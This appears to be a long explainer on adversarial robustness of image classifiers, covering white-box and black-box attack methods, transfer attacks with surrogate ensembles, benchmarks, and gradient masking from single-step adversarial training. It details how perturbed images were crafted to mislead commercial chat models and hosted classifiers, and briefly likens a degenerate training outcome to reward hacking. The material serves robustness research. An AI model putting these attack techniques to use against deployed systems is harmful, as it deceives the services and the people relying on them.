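# White-box and black-box adversarial robustness, and whether diverse ensembles resist transfer attacks

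## What does each kind of attacker know, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep answering correctly when someone alters its inputs to cause mistakes. Most research on it concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return a score for each class they can name (horse, deer, truck). The class with the highest score is the answer. The literature is large and not very reliable. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put it at more than 3,000 papers and said it was often unclear which proposed defences made models more robust and which only made the usual attacks less effective.

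Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has access to the model itself. A black-box attacker has only the model's answers, or only other models that do the same task. The answers to two questions depend on how researchers define an attack and count its successes: whether a model that withstands one kind of attacker also withstands the other, and whether several dissimilar models together do better than one.

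### The perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a set limit, so that a model misclassifies it. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and it usually caps the change to any one pixel. Digital images store the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to eight. A red value of 120, for example, could become anything from 112 to 128. In symbols, the cap is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, where $\delta$ is the list of changes. Some benchmarks instead use the $\ell_2$ norm, which limits the overall length of $\delta$ and so permits a large change to a few pixels.

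Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, give an extreme example from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They attack a test photograph of a horse within 8/255, and people no longer agree that the altered picture shows a horse. From a small human study, they estimate that about one in ten attacked images no longer fits its original label, and that people score around 90% on the images that their best network misclassifies.

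An ordinary network fails at much smaller perturbations than people do. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10 without a defence. It correctly classified 91.67% of clean test images, but only 39.15% under attack at 1/255, 6.46% at 2/255 and none at 8/255.

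People can often notice such changes at 8/255, although papers often describe them as imperceptible. Redgrave and Czajka showed 330 people bird photographs and asked whether somebody had tampered with each one. At 8/255, participants spotted the tampering more than 80% of the time. They had just seen examples of altered pictures and were looking for more, so a casual viewer would probably notice less.

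### Who knows what

A white-box attack uses full access to the target model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) and to the gradients computed from them. Anyone who downloads a model with published parameters has this access, as does an employee who can open the model's files or a thief who has copied them.

A company that keeps its model on its own servers may still let customers submit images and read the results. That is enough for a query-based attack, which repeatedly changes an input and uses the model's outputs to guide the changes. How much the attacker learns per query depends on what the service returns. If it returns a score for every class, the attacker can see whether the last change helped even when the predicted label stayed the same. If it returns only the top label, as a content filter does when it accepts or rejects an upload, the attacker learns something only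 where the label changes, and has to search along that boundary. The operator can also limit, charge for or monitor queries.

Some systems give an outsider no useful feedback. An attacker can still craft an adversarial example on a different model trained for the same task, called a surrogate, and submit that example to the target. This is a transfer attack. It can work because adversarial examples often carry over from one model to another, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio observed in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016). The attacker needs to know only what task the target performs, provided that suitable data or models for that task are public.

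Real attackers will not always fit one of these descriptions. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses the term gray-box for partial knowledge of the target, and describes attacks such as BASES that combine several surrogates and reweight them according to the target's replies. It also notes that query-based attacks generally succeed more often than transfer attacks. Knowing the defence is different from knowing the parameters, and an attack designed against a particular defence is called adaptive.

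### Attacks with and without gradients

Training a classifier means adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the correct class a low probability. A white-box attacker uses the same machinery the other way round, holding the parameters $\theta$ fixed and adjusting the image to raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one move:

1. Run the image $x$, with correct label $y$, through the model $f_\theta$ and compute the loss $L$.
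2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how steeply the loss rises or falls as each pixel value changes.
3. Move every pixel value by the whole budget, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative.

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\big)$$

The attack uses the sign of the gradient because the budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. If the loss were linear in the pixel values, the attacker would increase it most by changing every value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss, however small the slope. The loss would then rise by ε times the sum of the slopes' absolute values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values (32 × 32 × 3), so many small slopes can add up to a large increase.

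The loss is not a straight line, though, and a direction that was right at the start may be wrong eight levels away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It begins at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$, the projection, pulls back any pixel value that has gone past the budget or outside the valid range. A common setting is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps are enough to carry a pixel from its original value to the limit, which leaves six for corrections. Bartoldson and colleagues credit the single-step attack to Ian Goodfellow and colleagues and the many-step version to Aleksander Madry and colleagues.

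Square Attack needs no gradients. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, queries the model, and keeps the change only if the scores move towards a misclassification. It then tries another square.

### Adversarial training

The best-known defence builds the attack into training. Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples that the training program generates as it goes. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the objective as

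$$\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{x_i' \in S(x_i)} L(f_\theta(x_i'), y_i)$$

where $S(x_i)$ contains every image within the budget of training image $x_i$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: find the permitted change that does the most damage to the current model. The outer minimum is the defender's: choose parameters that keep the loss low even so. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so in practice PGD supplies an approximate answer for each batch of images, and the training program then updates the parameters on those altered images. The price is computation. By Bartoldson and colleagues' reckoning, a ten-step attack makes each training iteration nine times as expensive as a normal one. Many recent recipes also use a loss called TRADES, which balances performance on clean images against performance on attacked ones.

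### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation in the permitted set. An attacker's knowledge affects only how well the attacker can search that set, not robust accuracy itself. Computing the exact figure is generally intractable, even for very small networks, so in practice researchers report robust accuracy as the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. This is an upper bound, because a better attack might cause more errors, and a weak attack makes any model look robust. Certified methods prove a lower bound, which is often well below the real figure.

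Papers on black-box attacks more often give the attack success rate, the share of inputs on which the attack changes the model's answer. For a model with perfect clean accuracy the two are complements: a success rate of 30% means a robust accuracy of 70%. Below 100% the relation needs more care. Write $A$ for clean accuracy, $R$ for robust accuracy and $s$ for the share of correctly classified images on which the attack succeeds. Then

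$$R = A\,(1 - s)$$

In an example from the documentation for RobustBench, a public library and leaderboard of robust models, a model correctly classifies 46 of 50 test images, so $A$ is 92%. An attack succeeds on 19 of the 46, leaving 27 correct. Robust accuracy $R$ is therefore 54%, and $s$ is 19/46, or 41%. But some papers divide by all the inputs. Djilani and colleagues' formula does this and counts any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another. On the same 50 images, it would give between 38% and 46%, depending on how many of the four initially misclassified images change answer. In general, the result lies between $A - R$ and $1 - R$. Success rates from different papers therefore can't be compared without checking the denominator.

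### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Because the result depends so much on the attack, the field has settled on a common one, AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the previous ones failed to break. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the usual loss, and the other uses a margin between class scores that doesn't change if all the scores are multiplied by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. These three use gradients, which can be misleading, so the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use them. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. The user has no settings to tune, which removes the risk of tuning them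 badly. Croce and Hein combined different methods because on some classifiers one attack fails dramatically while another works, and because even attacks with similar overall scores tend to succeed on different images.

RobustBench ranks models by this test and assumes white-box access. It excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly, and models that run an optimisation loop for each answer, since these features tend to obstruct standard attacks without adding much robustness. Huang and colleagues observe that every competitive entry therefore relies on adversarial training. The leaderboard also has a column for the best known robust accuracy, in case another attack has done better than AutoAttack.

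That column determines first place on CIFAR-10. RobustBench ranks a network by Bartoldson and colleagues at the top with 73.71%, up from 44.04% for the 2018 model of Madry and colleagues. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering operation to that same network after training, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to the filter. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs with a budget of 4/255, the top figure is 62.12%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). This is also a MeanSparse model's AutoAttack score, and an adapted attack may well lower it too.

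The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and some published results are higher than the leaderboard's. Wu, Song and colleagues report better figures on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports better figures on ImageNet.

| Dataset and budget | Top RobustBench entry, robust | Same entry, clean | Higher published result, robust |
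|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 74.97% (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 42.66% (RobustBench) | 75.22% | 44.07% (Wu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12%, AutoAttack only (Bunzel) | 78.80% | 71.0% (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*) |

By the formula above, an attacker with full access to the top CIFAR-10 entry succeeds on about 21% of the images the model would otherwise classify correctly. Against an undefended network, the same attacker succeeds on all such images. The defence also lowers clean accuracy, which sets a ceiling on robust accuracy. Bunzel compared the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found them on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100. Relying on scale alone also looks impractical. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated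 that the 2024 methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach human performance on CIFAR-10, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the GPUs then current.

### Ensembles

An ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine the outputs of several models, called its members, into one prediction. Under averaging, the ensemble takes the mean of the members' probabilities for each class and picks the class with the highest mean. Under majority vote, each member predicts one class and the ensemble picks the most common one.

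Majority voting and averaging can give different results. Suppose the correct label is "horse" and three members give it probabilities of 0.60, 0.60 and 0.02, with the remainder on "deer". The vote is two to one for horse, but the mean probability of horse is 0.41, so averaging gives deer. The one wrong member outweighs the two correct ones because it is much more confident. An attacker who faces a vote of three has to make two members misclassify the input.

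Averaging the members' scores keeps the ensemble a smooth function of the image, so a white-box attacker can run PGD on it as if it were a single network. If the members vote instead, the output changes only in jumps and its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker has to attack the members' scores.

A few ensembles are already on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. MixedNUTS, in sixth place, combines an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one. Its clean accuracy of 95.19% is 1.5 percentage points above the top entry's, and its robust accuracy of 69.71% is four points below. The two networks were paired to recover clean accuracy, not to make them fail on different images.

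## Why do adversarial examples made for one model fool another?

A transfer attack succeeds only if two separately trained models get the same altered image wrong. The definition of an adversarial example gives no reason to expect this. A white-box attack follows the gradient of one network, which depends on that network's architecture, training images and random initial weights, so the altered image could easily fool that network alone.

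Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into halves and trained networks on each half. For one network, they searched for the smallest change to each test digit that caused an error. A second network of the same design, trained on the other half, misclassified only 5.9% of the altered digits, compared with 2.4% of digits with random noise of the same strength. When they enlarged the changes from a typical size of 0.06 per pixel to 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, while random noise of that strength still caused only 2.7% errors. A network of a different size, trained on the same images as the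 first, misclassified 26.2% of the digits with the original changes and 98% with the enlarged ones.

### From a finding to an attack

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned transfer into an attack on a commercial service. MetaMind, an online company, trained a digit classifier for them and returned only labels. The attack went as follows:

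1. Collect a few digits (150 in the main test) and ask the service to label each one.
2. Train a surrogate on those labels.
3. Shift each digit slightly in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest, ask the service to label the shifted digits, and add them to the training set.
4. Retrain and repeat for six rounds, then craft adversarial examples on the surrogate with FGSM and submit them.

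The surrogate classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, compared with the service's 94.97%, yet the service misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples crafted on the surrogate. When the researchers started instead from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the surrogate's accuracy fell to 67.00%, but the service still misclassified 78.72% of the examples. The perturbation budget was large, at 0.3 of the full brightness range, or nearly ten times 8/255. People can still read a high-contrast digit after a change of that size, but the same change would ruin many photographs.

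Adversarial examples can transfer even when neither model is a neural network. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, crafted examples on logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, and found that a decision tree misclassified 87.42% of them. Their neural network was the most robust, misclassifying at most 38.27% of the examples crafted on other kinds of model. They also combined five different kinds of model by majority vote, and examples crafted on the logistic regression fooled this ensemble 44.14% of the time. With a logistic regression surrogate and 800 queries, they got classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples, respectively.

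### What transfer costs in a linear model

A toy case shows what two models must have in common for this to work. It is an illustration, and real networks are not linear. Suppose the target's lead for the correct class, after an attacker adds a change $\delta$ to the image, is

$$h(\delta) = m - g \cdot \delta$$

Here $g$ is the unit vector in the direction that lowers $h$ fastest. The target is right as long as $h$ is positive, so the margin $m$ is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, the surface where the target's answer changes. A white-box attacker moves straight along $g$ and needs an $\ell_2$ budget of $m$.

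A transfer attacker doesn't know $g$ and moves along the surrogate's direction $s$, also of length one. Let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. A step of length $t$ along $s$ lowers the target's lead by only $tc$, so the attacker needs a budget of

$$t = \frac{m}{c}$$

The change must be $2m$ long if the cosine is 0.5, and $10m$ if it is 0.1. This is also why enlarging the changes mattered so much on MNIST. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the surrogate's boundary has usually not gone far enough to cross the target's.

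Transfer at modest budgets requires something that systematically aligns the models, because chance alignment is too weak. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image have a cosine with a typical magnitude of $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 0.018. If the models aligned only by chance, the attacker would need around 55 times the white-box budget. Half the time the cosine would be negative, and the change would move the target away from an error.

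Transfer also depends on the target's sensitivity. If its raw lead is $H$ and its gradient has length $G$, the margin is $m = H/G$ and the transfer budget becomes $H/(Gc)$, so a larger gradient lowers the budget for any surrogate. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis and colleagues identify the same two quantities, the alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients and the size of the target's input gradients, which they connect to the model's complexity. In the MetaMind work, Papernot and colleagues also observed that their surrogates' gradients correlated with the target's.

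### Gradients and decision boundaries

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the first explanation of transfer in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions, and that this also explains why adversarial examples transfer between architectures and training sets. If every model learns roughly the same linear weights for a task, perturbing an input in the same direction will worsen all of their predictions.

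The alignment was much weaker on large networks. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) compared three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, all ImageNet classifiers. Averaged over 100 photographs, the cosine between two networks' gradients was only 0.01 to 0.04, and they described the gradients as almost orthogonal. But each network takes about 150,000 pixel values (224 × 224 × 3), and the cosine between two random vectors of that length is typically about 0.003, positive or negative. An average of 0.02 over 100 images is therefore small, but far larger than chance would produce.

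Under the linear rule, a transfer attack at a cosine of 0.01 to 0.04 should need 25 to 100 times the white-box budget. The measured multiple was large, but somewhat smaller than that. With changes of 1.2 to 1.6 brightness levels (root mean square, out of 255), each network misclassified all the examples crafted on it, while the other networks still got 84% to 100% of them right. With changes of about 23 levels, the others got only 5% to 39% right. The larger changes were about 15 to 19 times the size of the smaller ones, but the true multiple may be larger because the smaller changes were not the smallest possible. Random noise of about 23 levels left accuracy at 67% to 86%. The strong transfer in this early work depended on larger changes than most current benchmarks would allow. For comparison, a budget of 8/255 limits any change to 8 levels.

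Liu and colleagues looked for the missing similarity in the networks' decision boundaries. They altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random one, and recorded each network's predicted label at each point of the resulting plane. The regions in which the five networks still classified the fish correctly had closely matching outlines, and they were narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. A gradient describes the slope at only one point, so two networks can have quite different gradients at the original photograph and still start to misclassify the fish at similar distances from it. VGG-16 also had a small region of misclassification close to the original image, which no other network shared. An attack that stops in such a region would fool VGG-16 alone, which fits the poor transfer of very small changes. However, one plane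 through one photograph is weak evidence for a claim about boundaries in 150,000 dimensions.

### Overlapping regions

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues studied how much two models' adversarial examples overlap. They counted how many mutually perpendicular directions from an image lead to adversarial examples. This count gives the dimension of the region in which the model errs, and two models' regions are more likely to overlap when that dimension is larger. For two fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the examples that transferred formed a 25-dimensional space. The two models' decision boundaries also lay at similar distances from the original images along these directions.

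In the toy model, one gradient is compatible with many attack directions. Suppose the attacker wants $k$ perpendicular directions that all work. The best arrangement tilts each of them equally towards $g$, so each has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{k}$ with $g$ and needs a perturbation of size $m\sqrt{k}$. Five times the white-box budget therefore allows 25 such directions. A budget well above the minimum is enough to explain a count of 25, without any unusual geometry. The more informative part of the finding is that so many of the directions worked on both networks.

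A later check on CIFAR-10 gave partial support. *PubDef* (2023), a paper on defending against transfer attacks from public models, collected 264 adversarial examples made from the same photograph on various source models and tested whether a few directions could account for most of the variation among them. Plots for three photographs showed some sign of this for the examples crafted on robustly trained models.

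### Features in the data

Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that models come to share similar gradients and overlapping regions because of the data. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), a survey, summarises their view that vulnerability is "a property of the dataset", because models learn features that are not robust. Such a feature does predict the class, but a small change to the image can reverse it. For example, photographs of cats might tend to contain a faint, fine-grained texture that people never notice. Any model trained purely for accuracy would gain by using it. An attacker who replaced it with the texture typical of dogs would fool all such models, whatever their architecture.

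This account fits the widest range of observations. It explains why examples transfer between networks whose training sets share no images, since both sets come from the same kind of data. It also explains transfer from a logistic regression to a decision tree, which has no gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), another survey, lists transfer even between models for different tasks, such as finding objects in a picture and outlining them. Those models share no decision boundary, but they may well rely on the same textures. If the account is right, changing the architecture alone will not make two models fail differently, because both still learn from the same data.

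The explanations are compatible. Shared features would give models partly similar gradients, which would make their regions of error overlap. It is less certain how far any of this holds at small budgets. Djilani and colleagues count ten theories of transfer, including these, and list the conditions under which researchers tested each. Most of the tests used large budgets and undefended or weakly defended targets, and their table marks only two as using a strict enough budget.

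### Why several surrogates work better than one

An attacker can look for a change that fools several surrogates at once, on the assumption that it will then rely less on the peculiarities of any of them. The toy model makes this precise. Take $N$ surrogates and suppose that every pair of models, target included, has gradients with cosine $\rho$. The attacker adds up the $N$ surrogate directions and moves along the sum. The sum has squared length $N + N(N-1)\rho$, and its product with the target's direction $g$ is $N\rho$. Dividing the second by the square root of the first gives the cosine with the target, and the budget is $m$ divided by that cosine:

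$$\text{budget} = \frac{m}{\rho}\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the attacker needs a budget of $2m$ with one surrogate, $1.63m$ with three and $1.48m$ with ten. Adding more surrogates never lowers the budget below $1.41m$. Each model's gradient has a part that all the models share and a part of its own. Adding the surrogates' gradients together cancels their own parts and leaves the shared one. The budget doesn't fall all the way to $m$ because the attacker still doesn't know the target's own part.

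Additional surrogates help much more when the models have little in common. With $\rho = 0.02$, near what Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet, the budget falls from $50m$ with one surrogate to $26m$ with four and $9.4m$ with 64. Adding more surrogates cannot bring it below $7.1m$.

The formula assumes that the target resembles the surrogates as much as they resemble each other. If the surrogates have a cosine of 0.5 among themselves but only 0.2 with the target, the attack needs a perturbation of $5m$ with one surrogate and $3.5m$ with an unlimited number. The perturbation stays large because the attacker finds only what the surrogates have in common, and the target shares less of it.

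### The first measurements

In 2016, Liu and colleagues held out each of their five networks in turn as the target and attacked the other four together. The attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success. The held-out network classified between 0% and 6% of the images correctly, compared with 5% to 39% when they used a single surrogate. Attacking four networks together also took less distortion, about 17 levels instead of 23.

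The difference was larger for targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong answer. When the adversarial examples were made on a single surrogate, the target gave the attacker's chosen label at most 5% of the time, even with changes of about 31 levels. When they were made on four surrogates, with about the same distortion, the target gave that label for 38% to 46% of images if it was a ResNet, 24% if it was VGG-16 and 11% if it was GoogLeNet. The surrogates for each ResNet target included two closely related models, so the VGG-16 and GoogLeNet figures are a better guide to an unfamiliar target.

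The same team then submitted targeted examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service with its own undisclosed model and labels. Clarifai returned a label close to the chosen one for 2% of the images crafted on VGG-16 and 18% of those crafted on four networks. The second set was also more distorted (about 31 levels, compared with 24), so the extra surrogates may not fully explain the higher rate.

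One result from these experiments shows that the linear explanation is incomplete. When the attack took a single step along the ensemble's gradient, with the distortion kept at about 17 levels, the held-out network classified 19% to 23% of the images correctly. Under the many-step attack, it classified at most 6% correctly. Recomputing the gradients at each step evidently finds shared weaknesses that the gradient at the starting point does not reveal.

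### From four surrogates to sixty-four

*Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) introduced BASES, a query-assisted attack, and tested it with up to 20 surrogate models. The success rate rose as the number of surrogates increased from 4 to 10 to 20. With 10 surrogates, 98% of targeted attacks on one network succeeded. Part of this success comes from querying the target model, so the figure overstates what transfer alone achieves.

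A study by a different team with the same leading surnames isolated the number of surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, drew between 1 and 64 surrogates from public collections of ImageNet models, with a budget of 8/255. They attacked 100 images and tested the results on seven networks outside the surrogate set. For targeted attacks, the success rate followed

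$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log N + C$$

where $\alpha$ depends mainly on the target and $C$ on the details of the attack. Each doubling of the surrogates adds the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 to 64 gains as much as going from one to two. The rule has to fail eventually, because a success rate cannot pass 100%. For untargeted attacks the team had to cut the budget to 2/255 to see the trend at all, since at larger budgets success soon reached the ceiling.

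They also proved that the attack's average loss approaches the best achievable value at a rate of $1/N$ as $N$ grows. The toy model's budget approaches its floor at the same rate. Their proof assumes that the surrogates and the target are independent draws from one population of models, and they note that public models, most of which were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, do not meet that condition.

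When the attack simply averaged the surrogates' gradients, the average shrank towards zero as the number of surrogates rose to 30, and the attack stalled. Low cosines between the gradients would produce this effect. In the toy model, the average of $N$ unit gradients has length $\sqrt{\rho + (1-\rho)/N}$, which for 30 surrogates and $\rho = 0.02$ is less than a quarter of a single gradient's length. The logarithmic trend appeared only with methods that favour directions on which the surrogates agree, such as the common weakness attack (CWA).

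To attack commercial chat models that accept images, the team used 12 versions of CLIP, a public network that matches pictures with text. They altered photographs so that CLIP would place them near pictures of a chosen object, then asked the chat models to describe them. An attack succeeded if the description mentioned the object. When the object was a cat, the success rates at 8/255 were 58% for GPT-4o, 56% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. At 16/255, they were 99%, 91% and 92% for a cat, but 52%, 42% and 50% for a car.

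The figures are for systems from 2024, and they also need care because the perturbations looked more like the chosen object as the number of surrogates grew. The team concedes that at budgets of 16/255 and above the task drifts towards generating a new image, so a model that reports a cat may be describing what is there. Under a stricter measure, which rejected visibly corrupted images, success at 8/255 was above 30% for most objects. The drift does support the shared-features explanation, because a perturbation that has to work on dozens of unlike models ends up containing patterns that all of them classify as a cat, and that people increasingly recognise as one too.

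### The 2026 benchmark

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested more than a hundred transfer attacks on the same 1,000 images with the same perturbation budget of 16/255. Their surrogates were mostly convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Half of their undefended targets were vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and learn how the patches relate. The comparison therefore shows how well an attack transfers between families of architectures.

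The baseline is MI-FGSM, a multi-step version of FGSM that keeps a running average of past gradients. The table compares it with two stronger methods. MBA fine-tunes its surrogates to produce many variants and attacks those. OPS uses a single surrogate and combines its gradients over many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. ViT and Swin are transformers.

| Attack and surrogates | Success on ViT | Success on Swin | Success on an adversarially trained network |
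|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, ResNet-50 only | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| MI-FGSM, four convolutional networks | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% |
| MBA, four convolutional networks | 53.7% | 82.1% | 48.6% |
| OPS, ResNet-50 only | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

Using four surrogates more than doubled the baseline's success rate on both transformers, but two-thirds of the images still failed to fool ViT. The same attack succeeded at least 99.4% of the time on the surrogates. It improved on the baseline by less than three percentage points on the adversarially trained network. Wang and colleagues count every wrong answer as a success, including mistakes the model would have made on the clean image. Even the weakest attacks in the benchmark score 38% to 40% on that network, so most of the 43.4% success rate there probably comes from errors the network would have made without the attack.

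OPS did better with one surrogate than any of the ensemble attacks did with four. Varying the image gives the attacker many slightly different gradients, which serves much the same purpose as having many models. A defender therefore cannot estimate the risk of transfer by counting the similar models an attacker could download. Varying the image also takes more computation, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future papers report how much.

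CWA, which the scaling study relied on, did worse here than plain averaging (23.9% against 32.2% on ViT). Gradients conflict more as surrogates are added, so four surrogates may produce too little conflict for CWA to help. The two studies also ran CWA for different numbers of steps, and the scaling study combined it with random changes to the image's frequencies.

The gap between architectures is clearest in targeted attacks. Examples crafted by plain averaging on the four convolutional networks produced the chosen label on at most 0.9% of images for any transformer. Targeted attacks in the 2024 scaling study used half the budget and reached 62% to 65% on a version of Swin, but their surrogates included several transformer families as well as convolutional networks. In the 2026 benchmark, L2T, which learns which image transformations to apply at each step, reached 84.3% on Swin with a single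 ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

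## Can a model withstand attackers who know it yet fall to attackers who do not?

An attacker with a copy of the model can do anything that an outsider can. The attacker can query the copy, train a surrogate on its outputs, or craft an adversarial example on another network and check whether it transfers. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) describes white-box attacks as a "strict super-set" of black-box attacks, so robustness to white-box attackers implies robustness to black-box ones. Researchers have nevertheless reported models that did worse against black-box attackers, usually because the white-box test was too weak.

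### The containment argument

Let $B$ be the set of attacks open to an outsider and $W$ the set open to someone who has the model, so that $W$ contains $B$. For image $i$, let $r_i(a)$ be 1 if the model still answers correctly after attack $a$, and 0 if it doesn't. If each attacker uses the best available attack on each of $n$ images, then

$$R_{\text{white}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in W} r_i(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in B} r_i(a) = R_{\text{black}}$$

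because adding attacks to a set can never raise the minimum.

Both attackers must have the same perturbation budget and success criterion. A transfer attack at 16/255 may well beat a white-box attack at 8/255, and an untargeted black-box attack may beat a targeted white-box one, without contradicting the inequality. The argument also assumes unlimited computation, since finding the best attack may require a great deal of it. If computation is limited, the inequality still holds as long as the white-box attacker has enough to do whatever the black-box attacker does.

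If the outsider also has unlimited queries, the two figures are equal. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take at most 17 values. An outsider could in principle submit all $17^{3072}$ permitted images, or about $10^{3780}$, and would find any adversarial example that exists. Real outsiders can try only a tiny fraction of these images, and they do worse than white-box attackers because they have less information about which ones to try.

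The inequality applies to attackers, not to particular algorithms. PGD is only one of the attacks in $W$, and a black-box algorithm can outperform it.

### An ImageNet model that seemed to break the rule

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network on ImageNet with adversarial examples from a single-step attack. The network then resisted single-step attacks but not multi-step ones. Multi-step examples transferred poorly between models, so the researchers concluded that the network should withstand black-box attackers.

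In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) checked this conclusion on 10,000 test images with a budget of 16/256. Their basic attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability. The table gives error rates, so higher numbers mean a more successful attack.

| Attack | Undefended Inception v3 | Inception v3 trained on single-step attacks |
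|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| White-box, single step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Single step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| White-box, random step and then a single gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| White-box, two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

The white-box single-step attack caused many more errors than the transferred one on the undefended network, but fewer on the trained network. There, the white-box attack added fewer than five percentage points to the clean error rate, while examples from Inception v4, an undefended network of a different design, added 14. Three other surrogates gave nearly the same result as Inception v4, with error rates of 35.2% to 35.9%. A larger network trained in the same way, Inception ResNet v2, misclassified 21.4% of white-box examples and 31.0% of those from Inception v4.

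Anyone who has the model can also run the transfer attack, and will then cause errors on at least 36.3% of images. The 26.6% figure measured only one poor white-box attack, so it does not show that the model is safer from people who have it than from people who don't.

A small change to that attack showed how weak it was. Tramèr and colleagues first moved each pixel value up or down at random by half the allowed amount, then computed the gradient at the new point and used the rest of the allowed amount to follow it. The modified attack still needed only one gradient computation, but it raised the error rate to 64.8% and beat an attack that took two gradient steps from the original image. Near the image, the trained network's gradients were less useful to the attacker than random directions.

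### How single-step training goes wrong

The training procedure itself produced these misleading gradients:

1. Finding the worst image within the budget is expensive, so single-step training uses whatever image the single-step attack produces.
2. The attack follows the gradient of the network that is being trained. Each update to the parameters therefore changes the attack as well as the network's answers.
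3. Training can now reach a low loss in two ways. The network can become correct on all the permitted images, or its gradients can change so that the attack produces harmless images. The training objective does not distinguish between these outcomes.
4. The ImageNet network ended up close to the second outcome, which Tramèr and colleagues call a degenerate minimum. Its loss curved sharply around each image, so the slope at the image was a poor guide to the loss at the edge of the budget.

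They compare this to reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

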